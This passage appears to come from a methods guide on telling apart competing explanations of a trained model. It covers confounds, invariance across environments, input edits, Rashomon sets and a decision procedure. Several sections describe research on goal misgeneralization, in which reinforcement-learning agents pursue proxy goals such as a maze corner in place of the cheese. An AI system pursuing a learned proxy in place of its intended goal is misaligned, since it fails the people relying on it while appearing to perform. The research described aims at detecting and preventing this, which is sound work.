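Analysts with labelled data from several hospitals, regions or years can test every candidate in each of these *environments*. Confounds often depend on local habits, such as where farmers keep their cows, while cows look much the same everywhere. A rule that holds in every environment is *invariant*, and analysts can treat invariance as evidence that the rule does not depend on a local confound.

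Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one region and 80% from another. A model that uses the background is 95% accurate in the first region and 80% in the second, while a model that uses the animal might be 92% accurate in both. Comparing the two regions shows that the model using the background is unstable, even if nobody had considered the background a possible confound.

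Testing a model on merged data from several sources can hide a flaw that testing on each source separately would reveal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) discusses a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that may have learned to recognise the hospital or the X-ray machine instead. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of images, with pneumonia in 40% of the images from one and 5% of those from the other. A network that recognises only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.75 on the merged data, but 0.5, no better than guessing, on the images from either hospital alone.

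A model that performs well in one environment may perform poorly in another. Kay and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy on familiar data closely tracked accuracy on new data, and others in which the two were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. They conclude that, in general, validation data from a different distribution is not a reliable basis for choosing a model.

Invariance can also mislead. A confound passes the test if it is equally strong in every environment, as it would be if farmers everywhere kept cows on grass. Two unstable confounds can cancel out. Suppose one predicts the label correctly in 80% of cases in the first region and 70% in the second, and the other does the reverse. A model that relies on each for a random half of the cases is then 75% accurate in both regions. Adding environments makes such coincidences less likely. To show that a model's accuracy is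 nearly the same everywhere, analysts need the equivalence test described earlier.

A useful feature can fail the test too. Suppose 90% of patients with a disease show a certain sign, and 10% of patients without the disease also show it. In a hospital where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those with the sign are ill. In a hospital where only 10% have the disease, 50% of those with the sign are ill. The share of ill patients who show the sign is the same in both hospitals. The analyst therefore has to decide which share should stay constant, and that depends on whether the feature is a cause or an effect of the disease. The data may not be enough to tell which it is.

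### Editing an input and changing the world

If changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record raises the predicted risk, the model uses asthma to predict risk. This does not show that asthma protects anyone, because the edit does not change the patient's lungs or treatment. To find out whether asthma is protective, researchers have to change something that affects patients.

Since no hospital would withdraw care from patients with asthma to test the model, a trial could instead give the extra care to randomly chosen patients without asthma. If fewer of them died than with ordinary care, that would support the doctors' explanation, though it would not directly measure the effect of asthma. Such trials are expensive. If 11% of patients died with ordinary care and 8% with extra care, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference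 at the usual 5% level. Comparing hospitals that already have different policies would be cheaper, but would require assuming that their patients are otherwise similar.

A feature can predict an outcome well without causing it. In the intensive-care study by Ross and colleagues, creatinine and urea both indicated kidney failure. Editing each value would show which one a network uses. But if both are only signs of kidney failure, a treatment that lowered one of them without helping the kidneys would not prevent any deaths, even though the networks could still predict deaths accurately. Doctors who plan to change a feature therefore need to know whether it is a cause, while developers who only want predictions do not.

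Analysts can also edit existing inputs to create ones on which the candidates disagree, when none are available. For example, an analyst could paste a cow onto a photograph of sand and see which candidates still predict "cow". But the edit does not determine the correct label. Anyone who labels the edited photograph "cow" has already decided that the label refers to the animal and not the terrain.

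### Situations that separate an agent's goals

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the competing explanations concern which goal the agent has learned. If a maze always has cheese in the top-left corner, an agent that heads for the corner earns the same reward as one that heads for the cheese. An agent that has learned to seek the corner, a *proxy goal*, may still navigate skilfully when the cheese is elsewhere, but it will go to the wrong place. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in modified video games and found that more varied training can reduce it.

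Tests can reveal which goal an agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Colour and shape each identified the object, so the reward did not determine which feature the agent should follow. They then put two objects at a time into new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 runs for each.

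The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents later trained with a second object often kept some preference for features of the first, so their final training task alone did not explain their behaviour. Someone still has to decide whether an agent should pursue crosses or red things, because these tests only show what it does pursue.

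Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used situations that separate the goals during training. They call a maze *distinguishing* if an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy goal while doing badly on the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, with total reward scaled from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most α on average. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best, it accepts this one whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, for example, the agent could fail in every distinguishing maze and still be accepted. The same problem arises in supervised learning when training tolerates some error and the confounded and true rules disagree on very few examples.

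To fix this, they train the agent for low *regret*, the best achievable reward in a maze minus the reward the agent earns. A second part of the training program, called the adversary, selects mazes with high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, mazes with cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the agent trains on them more often. High regret works better than low reward as a selection criterion, because an adversary selecting for low reward could choose mazes that no agent can solve. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available mazes.

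They compared this with ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes in three small grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, 1% was enough for ordinary training to succeed. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with less.

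The results depended on how well the program could estimate regret. The most flexible adversary did well in all three worlds if it was given the best achievable reward, even when only one maze in 100,000 was a distinguishing one. Otherwise, it estimated the best reward from the highest the agent had earned so far. This estimate was poor in a world where agents collect keys to open chests, because agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in the distinguishing mazes. Those mazes therefore seemed to have little regret, and the method did worse than ordinary training.

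Developers can use this method without knowing the proxy goal in advance, but they need access to distinguishing situations and a reward that is correct in them. When training contained no distinguishing mazes, the method worked only if the adversary could create some by editing other mazes. A reliable reward is equivalent to correct labels on disagreement points. It is easy to provide when the goal is to reach cheese in a maze, but much harder when people struggle to judge the agent's work.

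### When nothing separates the candidates

Sometimes the new labels are split evenly, or nobody can obtain any. In the two-feature example, suppose either rule A or rule B is right, and new inputs are spread evenly over the square. One option is to average the two rules' scores, which gives rule C, the sign of the scores' sum.

| Choice | If rule A is right | If rule B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Use rule A | No errors | 50% errors |
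| Average the scores | 25% errors | 25% errors |
| Abstain where A and B disagree | No errors, 50% unanswered | No errors, 50% unanswered |

If the two rules are equally likely to be right, choosing one gives an expected error of 25%, the same as averaging them. Averaging removes the risk of a very bad outcome, but also the chance of a perfect one. It blends the two explanations that the training had separated.

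*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) describes this choice in terms of aversion to ambiguity. Someone who picks a single model shows no aversion to the possibility that another model is right, while someone who averages over all models, including very unlikely ones, shows extreme aversion. Averaging over only the near-optimal models is in between.

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, take this middle course. They train accurate models on random subsets of the features, group them by their explanations and their responses to altered data, and let contrasting models from different groups vote. They treat a nearly even vote as a warning that the models may not suit the new data. They report AUC gains of more than 0.20 in some cases where a large share of the possible models was near-optimal. But a clear majority can still be wrong. If three of five models use the background,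 they outvote the two that use the animal, and if all five use the background, there is no warning.

Abstaining is safer if someone else can handle the unanswered cases. Lockfisch and colleagues measured how often 50 networks failed to agree on a diagnosis. This happened for 1.2% of blood cell images with one architecture and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. Referring every disputed ultrasound to a doctor would leave doctors with half of them, and networks trained to disagree could leave them with even more. Abstaining would also not catch the errors on other images, where all the networks made the same mistake.

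A better model can reduce the number of disputed cases. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger network for the ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network brought almost no improvement.

Researchers can report a finding's range across the near-optimal set instead of choosing one model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes such ranges for both statistics and individual predictions. If a bank refuses loans above a 15% risk of default and the candidates put an applicant's risk between 3% and 9%, they all lead to the same decision. If they put it between 8% and 22%, the decision depends on which candidate the bank uses. The range grows with the tolerance, and the true value can lie outside it if all the candidates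 are wrong. As a precaution when forecasting, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) selects the near-optimal models on validation data and measures their disagreement on separate test data.

Developers can also choose among the candidates using another requirement, such as fairness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers search sets of near-optimal models for less discriminatory ones.

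### A decision procedure

1. Write down the claim and what each candidate predicts about it, before collecting new evidence.
2. Look for disagreement points among inputs from the conditions where the model will be used. If there are none, collect more varied inputs. If the candidates agree on everything likely to occur, any of them will do for prediction, but their explanations remain unresolved.
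3. Label five disagreement points at random, using a source whose mistakes do not depend on the suspected confound. If one candidate is right on all five, provisionally choose it. Two equally good candidates would produce such a result about 6% of the time. Otherwise, label at least 15.
4. Test the chosen candidate separately in each available environment.
5. If people will act on the explanation by changing a feature, test the effect of that change in the world.
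6. If the candidates remain tied, abstain on disputed cases when someone can review them, and average when every case needs an immediate answer. For a published finding, report the range.

The evidence has to match the claim:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| This candidate predicts better in the new conditions. | Correct labels on randomly chosen disagreement points from those conditions |
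| It will also work in other places. | Labelled data from several environments in which possible confounds vary, with a margin set in advance |
| The model uses this feature. | Realistic edits to the input, including joint edits to features that carry the same information |
| Every accurate model of this kind needs the feature. | A range of importance over the whole near-optimal set that stays above the value for no reliance |
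| Changing the feature would change the outcome. | An experiment in the world, or natural variation with stated assumptions |
| The agent pursues the intended goal. | Its behaviour in situations where the intended goal and plausible proxy goals require different actions |
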